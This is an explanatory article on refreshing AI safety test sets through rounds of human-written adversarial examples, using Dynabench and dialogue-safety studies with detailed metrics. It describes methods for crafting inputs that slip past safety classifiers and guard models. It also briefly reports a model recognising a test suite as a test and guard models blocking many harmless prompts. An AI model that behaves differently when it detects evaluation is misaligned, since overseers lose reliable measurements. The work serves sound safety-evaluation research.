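# Refreshing AI safety test sets with rounds of human-written adversarial examples

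## Why safety test sets wear out and what adversarial rounds offer

Dynamic adversarial data collection is a method of building datasets in rounds. In each round, people write inputs meant to fool the current model, other people check the failures, and developers update the model before the next round. Natural language processing researchers developed the method between roughly 2015 and 2021, mostly to get better training data and harder tests for fairly small classifiers. The method is also relevant to current safety testing because many safety tests are fixed collections that anyone can download. A score on such a collection means less as developers train and tune against it.

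A safety test set is a collection of inputs with a rule for deciding whether a model handled each one safely. For a hate-speech classifier, which sorts text into hateful and not hateful, the rule is the correct label. *Hatemoji*, for instance, introduces HatemojiCheck, a set of 3,930 short statements for measuring how well a classifier handles hate expressed through emoji. The tester runs the classifier on the statements and compares its labels with the correct ones.

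With a chat model, the tester sends a prompt and judges the reply. The simplest test sets of this kind contain harmful questions to which the only safe response is a refusal. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) calls these refusal benchmarks. *AILuminate* (2025), from the engineering consortium MLCommons, is a larger test set, with 24,000 prompts spread evenly over 12 kinds of hazard.

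HatemojiCheck is a static test set, meaning a fixed and usually published collection. Most early safety tests were also static, including HateCheck, a diagnostic suite for hate-speech classifiers. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) lists systematic dynamic safety benchmarks as future work.

### How a published test set loses its value

A test score is useful when it predicts how a model will behave on similar inputs that it hasn't been tested on. Scores become less predictive when a model overfits to the test set, meaning that it does better on the test's items than on new items that measure the same thing. This can happen because test items leak into the training data, because developers train on data that closely resembles the items, or because developers repeatedly score candidate models on the set and release the one that scores highest. It is useful to distinguish these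 causes because their remedies differ.

Leakage, which researchers usually call contamination, can happen without bad intent because developers train large language models on text collected automatically from the web. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy a new benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, after which it is hard to filter out reliably. Even a gated benchmark, which users can download only with permission, may enter training data indirectly, for example through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

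Leakage made some of Anthropic's safety tests less reliable for Claude Opus 4. In the model's 2025 system card, the technical report released with it, Anthropic reported that about 150,000 published transcripts from one of its safety experiments had entered the pretraining data. The experiment had a fictional setting, but the transcripts lacked the instructions that explained the fiction. An early version of the model began to bring up details of the setting as if they were real, most often when a prompt used the experiment's distinctive format or touched on animal welfare. Further training removed most of this behaviour, and Anthropic thought a wider influence on the model very unlikely, but it could no longer rely on the related tests as it had for earlier models. Anthropic now adds canary strings to the transcripts it publishes, which are distinctive markers that let a filter find and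 drop a file.

The newest figures on leakage come from tests of capability, not safety. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models (models without any tuning for chat) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. An item counted as leaked only if the model went on to write out its complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake from the original. The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base was 9.1%. Marking every leaked item wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. This correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those items unaided. But safety test sets circulate through the same channels, and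 there is little reason to expect them to leak less.

A developer can tailor a model to a test without training on the test items themselves, by generating look-alike examples or by tuning the model to the answer format and to whatever the grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing." Its typical sign is a high score that falls when the test changes slightly. When researchers altered the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks, the success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may also be harder, which would explain part of the drop.

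Safety researchers openly use published test prompts as development material. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pooled prompts from seven public collections, including the safety tests HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. After removing near-duplicates, it set aside about 41,000 prompts for analysis and for building a defence for reasoning models, and held back 2,000 for testing. This is sound practice within one project, but a model with such a defence may have an advantage on HarmBench that does not carry over to requests from outside the pool. Keeping test prompts secret only partly solves this problem. AILuminate's practice prompts and its confidential official prompts were drawn at random from the same group, so a developer who trains on the practice prompts is training on prompts much like the official ones.

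Repeated scoring can inflate a result even when no test item, or anything like one, has entered the training data. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a classifier, each of which would be right on 90% of all relevant inputs, and scores them all on the same 500 items. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score near 92.5%, so reporting that score would overstate its accuracy by about 2.5 points. In practice, the versions will tend to fail on the same items, which shrinks the effect. Measurements of this effect on safety sets are hard to find, but their designers clearly worry about it. MLCommons keeps the 12,000 official *AILuminate* prompts confidential "to prevent or at least resist overfitting", offers developers 12,000 practice prompts, and holds reserve prompts that it can rotate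 into the official set.

An outside evaluator usually sees only the combined result. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which block harmful requests before they reach a chat model, on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, so a buyer going by that score would have chosen it, but it also had the largest drop, to 33.8% on the new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, but it started at only 56.2%. The new prompts were few and subtler in style, so the gap reflects both difficulty and overfitting, and Young does not treat it as proof of contamination.

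A fixed suite can also fail because the model recognises it as a test. In a system-card passage quoted by Simon Willison in an October 2025 blog post, Anthropic said it was withholding full results from an older test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the situation looked like a test, and because the suite consisted of many variants of only three scenarios. In 2026 Anthropic noted substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios, but a broad search through new simulated settings still found other harmful behaviour.

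### What happens in a round

An adversarial round supplies inputs that did not exist when developers trained the model. It has four steps:

1. The organisers choose a target model, and annotators write inputs that they expect it to get wrong. They see its response at once and can try again.
2. Validators, who did not write the input, check whether the annotator's label is correct and the model really failed.
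3. The organisers add the confirmed failures to the dataset, often together with attempts that did not fool the model.
4. Developers retrain or replace the target model, and the next round starts against the new one.

Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) gives a mild example. The target model judges whether restaurant reviews are positive, and the annotator writes a glowing review in which the tacos are "to die for" and it "stinks" that the writer cannot come back soon. A person reads this as praise, but a model that relies on single words may not. *Introducing Dynabench* also compares a static test to a written exam that a student can pass by memorising facts, and the adversarial loop to an oral exam with unexpected questions.

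If developers finished training a model before the round, the new inputs cannot have leaked into its training data. New inputs also rule out selection by repeated scoring, as long as the developer does not test version after version on the same batch. How well they guard against training on similar data depends on how inventive the annotators are. If annotators reuse tricks from earlier rounds, and the model has trained on those rounds, the new items will resemble its training data.

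Organisers measure a round by its fooling rate, the share of submitted inputs that the target model gets wrong according to the annotators, and its validated model error rate, the share that other people confirm as errors. If annotators submit 100 short texts to a hate-speech classifier and its label differs from theirs on 40, the fooling rate is 40%. If validators then side with the classifier on 10 of those 40, the other 30 are confirmed errors, and the validated model error rate is 30%.

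The organisers drop the 10 disputed texts and keep 90. In this example, 50 of these are hateful and 40 are not. The classifier flagged 44 texts as hateful, 32 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are hateful: 32/44, or 73%.
- Recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier caught: 32/50, or 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it comes to 68 on a scale from 0 to 100.

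An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the share of hateful items in the test set. A classifier that flagged all 90 texts would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 56% and an F1 of 71, which is higher than the F1 of the classifier in the example.

Both error rates are measured on texts that people wrote to defeat this particular classifier, so a validated model error rate of 30% does not mean that the classifier misjudges 30% of ordinary posts. When the rate falls from one round to the next, the model may have improved, or the annotators may have run out of ideas.

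### From programming contests to Dynabench

Language researchers borrowed the practice of setting builders against breakers from computer security. In the Build It, Break It, Fix It contests, described in 2016, teams wrote programs to a specification, attacked one another's programs and then repaired their own. A language edition followed in 2017, in which breakers wrote sentences to cause errors in other teams' language-processing systems. Separately, a 2015 project called Beat the Machine had taken a similar approach, challenging people to find a predictive model's "unknown unknowns". In 2019, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) applied the build-and-break method to dialogue safety.

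Adversarial NLI, a dataset from 2020, was built in three explicit rounds. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage implies a second sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators received a passage and a label, and had to write a second sentence that fitted the label but fooled the model. In the first round, the target was a single BERT-Large, a language model from 2018. In the later two, it was a group of stronger RoBERTa-Large models whose training data included the earlier rounds. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) reported that models of that time with over 90% accuracy on the standard static sets scored no higher than 50% on the items from rounds two and three.

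Facebook launched Dynabench in September 2020 to run such rounds in public, for many tasks on one website. A visitor picked a task, typed an example and almost immediately saw the model's prediction with its probabilities. An inspection tool showed how much each word had contributed to the prediction. The visitor could then give the correct label and say why the model might have failed, and other people checked the example afterwards. Each task had academic owners, who could also connect paid crowdworkers to the same system. The platform started with four tasks, and Kiela and colleagues gave these totals in 2021:

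| Task | What the model decides | Owners' institutions | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Whether a passage implies a sentence, contradicts it or does neither | UNC Chapel Hill | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | Which words of a passage answer a question | University College London | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | Whether a text is positive, negative or neutral | Stanford | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
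| Hate speech | Whether a statement expresses hate against a protected characteristic | Alan Turing Institute, Simon Fraser University | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

The tasks used different interfaces and target models, as Kiela and colleagues point out. The owners of the hate-speech task also hired and trained analysts for their four rounds instead of using crowdworkers. The last column therefore doesn't show that hate speech was the hardest task for models.

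In September 2021 Facebook AI (2021) opened Dynabench to other researchers' tasks. It later handed the project to MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, and a notice on the old code repository, Facebook Research's *Dynabench*, now directs contributors to MLCommons. MLCommons reported more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 contributed examples when it announced its Dynabench working group. It has since combined Dynabench with DataPerf, a series of contests on dataset quality, under one working group on data-centric machine learning.

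It is less clear whether any safety task is still running. As of July 2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page listed "a major task, such as Safety" as a planned addition to Dynabench and mentioned no current hate-speech round. The 41,255 hate-speech examples are probably a finished dataset, and anyone who wants new safety rounds will probably have to organise them.

Others have done so outside the original four tasks. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) collected about 11,000 examples for a German hate-speech dataset. They saw a need for new ways to support annotators, because adversarial collection can be slow and costly and each person has a limited number of ideas.

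### Training data and test data

Researchers can use the examples from a round as training data or test data, and the early literature discusses both. Kiela and colleagues thought it obvious that having a model in the loop helps evaluation. They were less sure that it helps training, where results were mixed. Replacing ordinary training data with an equal amount of Adversarial NLI data improved models, especially when the training set was small, but a study of another kind of human-edited data found no better generalisation. Most later experiments have also been about training. Researchers have done less to test directly whether new rounds keep a test informative for longer, which is the claim that matters for refreshing a safety test.

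An item can't be used both to train a model and to test it, because training on the item contaminates the model's score on it. In the hate-speech task, developers retrained the target model after each round on everything the annotators had written so far, so those texts could no longer serve as a fresh test of it. The researchers measured progress on HateCheck instead, where the final model scored 94%. *Hatemoji* separated the two uses from the start, with HatemojiCheck as the test and 5,912 separately collected adversarial examples for training.

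Organisers can also split one round and train on part of it. The same people wrote both parts, using many of the same tricks, so the held-back part mainly measures whether the model has learned those tricks. A round kept entirely out of training is a stronger test, but it too stays useful for only a limited time once it is public. Dynabench's policy of releasing all the data it collected suited research on training, but it also turned every completed round into a static test set, as open to leakage and tuning as any other.

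## Setting up the loop: target model, task and rule for success

Before the first round, organisers decide which model the annotators will attack, what counts as a failure and what an annotator must do to succeed. These decisions limit which weaknesses a round can find and affect how to interpret its scores. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) describes an early safety study that ran the loop several times, in enough detail to examine each decision.

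Dinan and colleagues wanted a classifier that would recognise offensive chat messages even when people tried to slip them past it. They trained on most of each round's messages and tested on the rest, so the study is relevant to both training and testing. They have also published the messages by round, along with trained classifiers. This makes the study easy to inspect, but it means the messages can't serve as a fresh test of any current model.

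### The 2019 design

The researchers started with BERT-base and trained it on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They merged six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, into a single "offensive" label, which applied to roughly 10% of the comments. This starting classifier, called A0, reached an F1 of 83.4 on held-out Wikipedia comments, compared with 71.4 for a simpler classifier that averages word vectors.

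All these F1 scores are for the offensive class. The researchers preferred this to a weighted F1, which averages the scores of both classes, weighted by class size. When nine messages in ten are safe, the weighted F1 mostly reflects how well a classifier handles the safe ones. On the adversarial messages described below, A0 caught no offensive messages and still had a weighted F1 of about 85.

Annotators had to write messages that were not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". The researchers chose this everyday wording to cover many kinds of unacceptable content without imposing their own definitions. This standard of manners is much broader than a typical hate-speech policy, and it leaves borderline cases to the annotator's judgement.

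The annotators were crowdworkers playing a game in which they could earn up to five points, with two tries at each point. After each try, they saw whether the system had marked their message as OK, so the second try could build on the first. The points had no cash value, but the researchers paid bonuses for good effort.

An annotator earned a point by writing a message that they considered offensive but the target marked as safe. In round 1 the target was A0. From round 2 onwards, both A0 and the latest retrained classifier had to mark the message as safe. Each round ended with 1,000 successful messages, of which the researchers used 800 for training, 100 for tuning and 100 for testing. After each round, they trained a new classifier on the Wikipedia comments and the training messages from all rounds so far, producing A1, A2 and A3 in turn.

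A binary classifier also needs safe examples, so the researchers added nine for every offensive message, to match the proportions in the Wikipedia data. They took these from ConvAI2, a collection of small talk between pairs of people getting to know each other, and two crowdworkers checked each one.

Finally, the researchers collected 3,000 offensive messages from people who had the same instructions but no model to beat. They call these the standard messages and trained classifiers S1, S2 and S3 on the first 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 of them, split in the same way. This comparison group let them separate the effect of the adversarial game from the effect of having more chat-style data. They had no group that attacked the same unchanged model in every round, so they could not isolate the effect of updating the target. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) later included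 such a group, alongside one with no model and one with an updated model.

### What the annotators wrote

The game became harder over the three rounds. It then became easier when the researchers changed the task and had annotators reply to an existing conversation instead of writing a single message (last column below).

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | With dialogue context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
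| Target models | A0 | A0 and A1 | A0 and A2 | A0 and A3 |
| Average score out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 2.89 |
| Share of attempts that fooled every target | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| Collected messages with profanity | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Collected messages with the word "not" | 5.8% | 5.5% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

The rule for success became stricter after round 1, but nearly all of the fall in scores came from the retrained classifiers. Only 0.6% of attempts in round 2 and 0.8% in round 3 got past the newest classifier and were then stopped by A0.

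The high fooling rate in round 1 reflects A0's weakness as much as the annotators' skill. A0 had learned from arguments between Wikipedia editors, and it missed 42% of the offensive messages in the standard test set, whose writers were not trying to fool a model. A1 missed about 15% of these messages and A2 missed 11%. In each round, the fooling rate was roughly twice the target's miss rate on these ordinary messages, or a little less. The comparison is rough because the fooling rate includes attempts that only the writer had judged to be offensive. Still, measuring how often the target fails on ordinary inputs before the round begins seems an easy precaution for any new loop.

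The adversarial messages were also worded differently from the standard ones. A word list found profanity in 18.2% of the standard messages, at least seven times the rate in any adversarial round, while only 2.8% of the standard messages contained "not". The researchers then had people label 100 standard messages and 100 from round 1 without knowing which were which. Figurative language appeared in 19% of the adversarial sample and 11% of the standard one, and 14% of the adversarial sample required knowledge of the world, compared with 8% of the standard one. One adversarial message included the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word.

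The mix of harms also shifted. Bullying made up 60% of the standard sample but only 28% of the adversarial one, and attacks on protected groups rose from 16% to 25%. Nobody had asked annotators for this change. They presumably moved towards whatever fooled the target model, so the balance of topics in an adversarial test set partly reflects the target's weaknesses.

In the version with dialogue context, annotators saw part of a ConvAI2 conversation and had to continue it offensively. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless alone, but cruel as a reply to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. A3 had more training than any earlier target, but only on single messages, and the average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89. When the researchers trained new classifiers on these exchanges, the best design reached an F1 of 66.4 with the conversation as input and 59.0 without it. A falling fooling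 rate is therefore evidence of improvement only on the kind of input that annotators were allowed to write.

The two success figures for this version are inconsistent. If 76.8% of attempts succeed and each point allows two tries, the average score should be near 4.7, not the reported 2.89. The same calculation comes close to the reported scores for the other three rounds, so one of the two figures is probably wrong or measures something different. Either way, annotators found the task easier than round 3.

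### Scores that are zero by construction

The researchers tested every classifier on every test set. The most useful part of their grid of F1 scores is below.

| Test set | A0 | S1 | S3 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Standard messages | 68.1 | 83.3 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial round 1 | 0.0 | 51.7 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
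| Adversarial round 2 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial round 3 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |

All five zeros follow from the rule for success. A message entered round 2 only if A0 and A1 had both marked it as safe. When the researchers later ran A1 on the round 2 test messages, it marked them as safe again, so its recall and F1 were both 0. Because the rule guaranteed this result, A1's score doesn't measure how it compares with other classifiers.

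The rule also explains why A1 seems to beat its successor, A2, on round 3. Messages in that round had to get past A0 and A2, so A2 caught none of the 100 offensive ones, while A1, which they didn't have to get past, caught 22. If the annotators had attacked A1 instead of A2, A1 would have caught none. Any test set selected against a model is biased against that model, so a ranking based on a round should leave out the models attacked in that round.

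Some datasets avoid giving the target a score of zero by including items it got right. *DynaSent* (2020), the sentiment dataset on Dynabench, has test sets chosen so that the target scores exactly at chance, an F1 of 33.3 with three labels. This score looks less strange in a table than a zero, but the choice of items also fixes it in advance.

Nobody attacked S3, so selection against it cannot explain why its scores fall from 68.6 to 31.8 to 13.7 over the three rounds. S3 caught 58, 20 and 8 of the 100 offensive messages. The later messages were harder even for a classifier outside the loop, which is the study's best evidence that adversarial rounds can produce useful test items and not just messages that exploit one model's quirks.

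S3 used the same BERT model and Wikipedia comments as the targets, so it probably missed many of the same messages. A very different classifier might have found the later rounds easier. The drop from round 1 to round 2 is much clearer than the drop from round 2 to round 3. S3 went from 20 catches to 8, which chance alone is unlikely to explain, but S1 went from 6 to 7. With just 100 offensive test messages per round, the study only weakly supports the claim that round 3 was harder than round 2 for outside models.

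The fairest comparison of training data in the grid is between A1 and S1 on round 3. Each had trained on 800 new offensive messages, none of them from that round, and A1 scored 32.1 against 12.3 for S1, which favours adversarial data. A3's score of 59.9 is harder to interpret because A3 had trained on 800 other messages from round 3. Even so, it missed half of the offensive messages in the test. The researchers ran no fourth round of single messages against A3, so they did not measure how their final classifier would have handled a new attack of the same kind.

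### The hard safe inputs that nobody wrote

Annotators in this study wrote only offensive messages, and every safe message in the adversarial test sets came from ordinary small talk. The tests therefore contained few or no messages that sound alarming but are harmless, such as "My neighbour called me an idiot and I cried all evening". A classifier could block all such messages with little or no effect on its score.

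Another risk is that, because the two classes come from different sources, a classifier can do well partly by learning what ConvAI2 small talk looks like and flagging whatever differs from it. The study has no test that would rule this out.

The Wikipedia comments give a partial measure of false alarms, since the safe ones include real disagreements. From A0 to A3, recall on this test rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 1,000 offensive comments, A3 would catch about 45 more than A0, but it would wrongly flag about 345 safe comments, compared with about 140 for A0.

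S3 trained on as many new messages as A3 and kept a precision of 82.2% on the Wikipedia test, so extra data alone does not explain the loss. Even among the easy safe messages in the standard test, A3 wrongly flagged about 3%, compared with 1% for S3.

Part of the cause may be that the researchers set each classifier's decision threshold to get the best F1 on tuning data from the same sources as the test. When the safe messages in that data are easy, a classifier can flag more aggressively with few false alarms, and the false alarms become common only on harder material. A team that looked only at the adversarial rows of the grid would have chosen A3 and missed this problem.

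### One target or several

Organisers who attack several models must decide how many an annotator has to fool. Suppose two models each fail on 30% of attempts, independently. Then 9% of attempts succeed if annotators must fool both models, and 51% succeed if fooling either is enough. Real models share many weaknesses, which brings these figures closer together, but the choice still affects the cost of a round and what each item shows about the models.

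Dinan and colleagues required annotators to fool every target model, so each item was known to defeat more than one. In their case, however, A0 was so much weaker than its successors that including it added almost nothing. The requirement would be more useful with two strong models from different developers.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead trained several versions of the same model from round 2 onward and picked one at random for each turn, so that annotators could not simply exploit the quirks of a single version. They also allowed ten tries, up from five in round 1. The base model's score on its own round was then no longer fixed at zero, but it was still only about 20% in both later rounds, where guessing would give 33%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the annotators had found weaknesses common to that type of model.

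The most permissive rule counts a prompt as successful if it causes any one failure. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler*, asked volunteers for innocent-looking prompts that lead image generators to produce harmful pictures. Each prompt went to five models, and the volunteer saw up to 12 images in random order, without knowing which model had made which. The volunteer needed to submit only one harmful image for the prompt to count. This rule suits a search for new kinds of failure, but a prompt's success against one model is little evidence about the other four until someone tests them separately.

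The strength of the target matters too, but questions written against a weak target can still be useful for training. *Beat the AI* (2020) collected 36,000 reading-comprehension questions against progressively stronger models. RoBERTa learned nearly as much from questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model, as from questions written against RoBERTa itself. Its F1 scores were 39.9 and 41.0 respectively on questions that it could not answer after ordinary training.

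A weak target is a bigger problem when the aim is to build a test. In the 2019 study, S3, which was trained only on ordinary offensive messages, caught 58% of the messages that had fooled A0. A test made of such messages would soon stop separating good classifiers from one another. Kiela and colleagues advise using the best available model or models, which seems right for a safety test. However, a team that wants to know about one particular deployed system should attack that system, even if stronger ones exist.

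### One error type or both

A safety filter can miss harmful content or block harmless content, and an adversarial loop can target either error. Asking writers to look only for missed harm makes the instructions simpler and puts all the effort into the error that usually matters most. However, false alarms can then increase unnoticed, as the Wikipedia test showed.

This blind spot can be large in recent filters. *Exstill* (2026) reports how several current guard models handled the hardest 1,000 prompts in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 73% and 82% of them, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged 91%, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 11%. The comparison includes the Exstill developers' own guards, which flagged 7% and 15%, so the developers had a reason to choose a test on which rivals do badly. Still, *TRACE*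 (2026) found a similar imbalance among 18 guard models. Some, including the ShieldGemma series, wrongly blocked safe content far more often than they missed harm.

A model can get a respectable F1 score while wrongly blocking most safe inputs. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial guardrail that its maker, the security company Sangfor, updates in rounds with AI-written data. Before any of these rounds, the guardrail caught 97.4% of harmful inputs written as role-play but also blocked 66.9% of the safe ones, and its F1 was still 84.1. On requests for help with gambling, it mostly made the opposite error, catching only 42.6% of harmful inputs and wrongly blocking 17.8% of safe ones. Organisers can't know in advance which way a model will err on a new threat, so they have good reason to look for both errors from the start.

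There are several ways to do so:

- **Assign the label.** The labels that Nie and colleagues assigned to annotators ensured that their rounds covered every class. In a safety loop, organisers could ask half of the annotators for harmful inputs that the filter passes and half for harmless inputs that it blocks.
- **Let annotators write both.** Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, report that 54% of the entries in Dynabench's hate-speech rounds were hateful. Many entries were minimal edits of others.
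- **Pair each harm with a harmless counterpart.** *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) builds training data in this way, keeping the topic and the alarming vocabulary while changing the intent. When Ming and colleagues add a new category of harm, all the safe examples come from the same topic, such as texts that discourage gambling.
- **Keep the false alarms.** *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) runs automated rounds against a guard that checks the actions of AI agents. Each round starts from 100 threatening and 100 harmless scenarios, and harmless actions that the guard wrongly blocked go into the next training set.

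The last two examples come from training pipelines in which models write the data, but the same methods would work for test items written by people. Ming and colleagues report that the share of role-play inputs wrongly blocked fell from 66.9% to 1.7%, with no loss of recall, after five rounds of updates, the fifth of which targeted role-play. That drop is too large to ignore, even though Sangfor employees co-wrote the study and its test items came from the company's own traffic.

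For a test, organisers should report missed harm and false alarms separately. They should also add a sample of ordinary inputs, as Kiela and colleagues recommend, to show how often a filter fails in normal use.

### Free writing or given topics

Annotators who write freely can discover failures that nobody had thought to list, but they also tend to repeat whatever works. *DynaSent* tested this by having some annotators write sentences from scratch and others edit a sentence from a real restaurant or shop review. Many of those writing from scratch discovered that the model made mistakes when a sentence reported someone else's praise and then contradicted it. They wrote dozens of such examples, including one about a place that others had wrongly expected to be great. The edited sentences were longer, used a more varied vocabulary and looked more like real reviews.

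The team dropped free writing after the pilot and kept the existing free examples out of its test sets. In a safety test, the same repetition could mean that 1,000 items measure only a few weaknesses. Models can also learn the habits of individual writers, so Nie and colleagues reserved some annotators for the test set. RoBERTa scored 49.7% on those annotators' items, compared with 53.7% on the full test.

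As a compromise, Dinan and colleagues gave annotators a topic for half of the single messages, drawn from a list of 1,365 that included Gouda cheese, bowling and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Such topics vary the vocabulary without telling annotators which kind of harm to look for.

Organisers who need to cover particular harms can give annotators more specific instructions. *STAR* (2024) divides an area of risk into parameters and generates a separate instruction for each attempt to attack a chat model. One instruction might be for hate speech about a group defined by race or gender alone, and another for hate speech about a group defined by both. Covering the parameters evenly makes it easier to say where a model is weak, but annotators will rarely find a harm that the parameters leave out.

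Recent evidence suggests that these instructions affect results considerably. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods for attacking AI systems, then ran simulations in which only the instructions changed. The area of risk named in the instructions influenced the attack success rate nearly as much as the choice of target model did. The simulated attackers were AI models, so the effect on human annotators may differ. Even so, if a round turns up few failures of some kind, organisers should check whether the instructions led anyone to look for them.

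For most safety tests, it seems best to assign topics for the harms that the test must cover and allow some free attempts to find what those topics miss. Organisers should record whether each item came from an assigned topic or a free attempt. They can then check whether the free attempts found anything new, and add it to the topics for the next round.

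## Managing annotators over several rounds

During a project that runs for months, annotators may get better at fooling models, tire of it or leave, and organisers often rewrite the instructions after seeing what went wrong. Any of these changes can affect a score as much as a change in the model. The four hate-speech rounds on Dynabench are unusually well documented, because Vidgen and colleagues describe what they changed between rounds and tested every target model on every round. Their main aim was better training data, but their held-out test sets also show how scores changed from one round to the next.

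### Four rounds with changing instructions

The rounds ran from September 2020 to January 2021. Two experts in online hate supervised 20 annotators. Each annotator had half a day of training and at least one individual session, and the team met briefly every working day. The first target model, M1, was a RoBERTa classifier trained on about 469,000 texts from 11 existing datasets. Retraining after rounds 1, 2 and 3 produced M2, M3 and M4.

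Annotators wrote about 10,000 entries in each round, both hateful and harmless, but the task changed each time:

1. In round 1 they invented whatever they liked, guided only by the model's responses.
2. In round 2 they worked from a list of 22 suggested weaknesses, such as rhetorical questions, deliberate misspellings and, on the harmless side, rude remarks about objects.
3. In round 3 they searched for real hateful content online and wrote entries inspired by it. They had to change anything they found substantially before entering it.
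4. In round 4 they did the same for an assigned target group, such as Muslims or women. They also looked for harmless texts that a model might misread, such as neutral discussions of the group.

From round 2 onwards, half of the entries were perturbations, minimal edits that change an example's correct label. For example, an entry claiming that Muslims are a threat to the UK becomes harmless if "not" is inserted or "Muslims" is replaced with "the local council". A classifier that reacts only to the words "Muslims" and "threat" will probably give the original and the negated version the same label, so it will get one of them wrong. Annotators wrote the perturbations offline, without seeing how the target model responded.

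The fooling rate halved over the four rounds, with most of the fall coming after round 1:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
| Fooling rate | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Hateful entries that the model missed | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| Harmless entries that the model flagged | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| Share of hateful entries that were subtle or implicit | Not recorded | 15% | 24% | 29% |

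The error rates by label come from the table in Vidgen and colleagues' paper. The paper's text swaps the two labels, but only the table fits the class counts. Round 1 had 7,197 hateful and 3,960 harmless entries, so error rates of 49.2% on hateful entries and 64.6% on harmless ones give an overall rate of 54.7%. Swapping the labels would give 59.1%.

After round 2, the overall rate fell only because the models flagged fewer harmless entries. They missed slightly more of the hateful ones, partly because annotators moved towards subtle abuse, which fooled the models 46% of the time, compared with 18% for threats. If round 4 had contained the same mix of hate types as round 2, M4 would have missed about 29% of the hateful entries, almost exactly the share that M2 missed. Either the models had stopped improving on hate, or the annotators' entries had become harder as fast as the models improved.

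The large drop between rounds 1 and 2 is also hard to interpret. The published rates appear to include the perturbations, since the overall figure of 36.6% matches an average over all 41,255 entries. Annotators could not keep revising a perturbation until it fooled the model, so perturbations may have fooled it less often than other entries did. In that case, the fooling rate would have fallen somewhat even if M2 had been no better than M1. Kiela and colleagues report a higher figure of 43.9% for the same project, presumably because they counted differently.

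### Scores on old and new rounds

Vidgen and colleagues measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries. They also trained extra models on single rounds, but nobody attacked these models. The scores below are averages over five training runs, and repeated runs of the same model typically differed by about a point.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
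|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Existing datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| M2 | The same, plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| M3 | The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| M4 | The same, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Extra model | Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Extra model | Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Extra model | Round 3 only | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |

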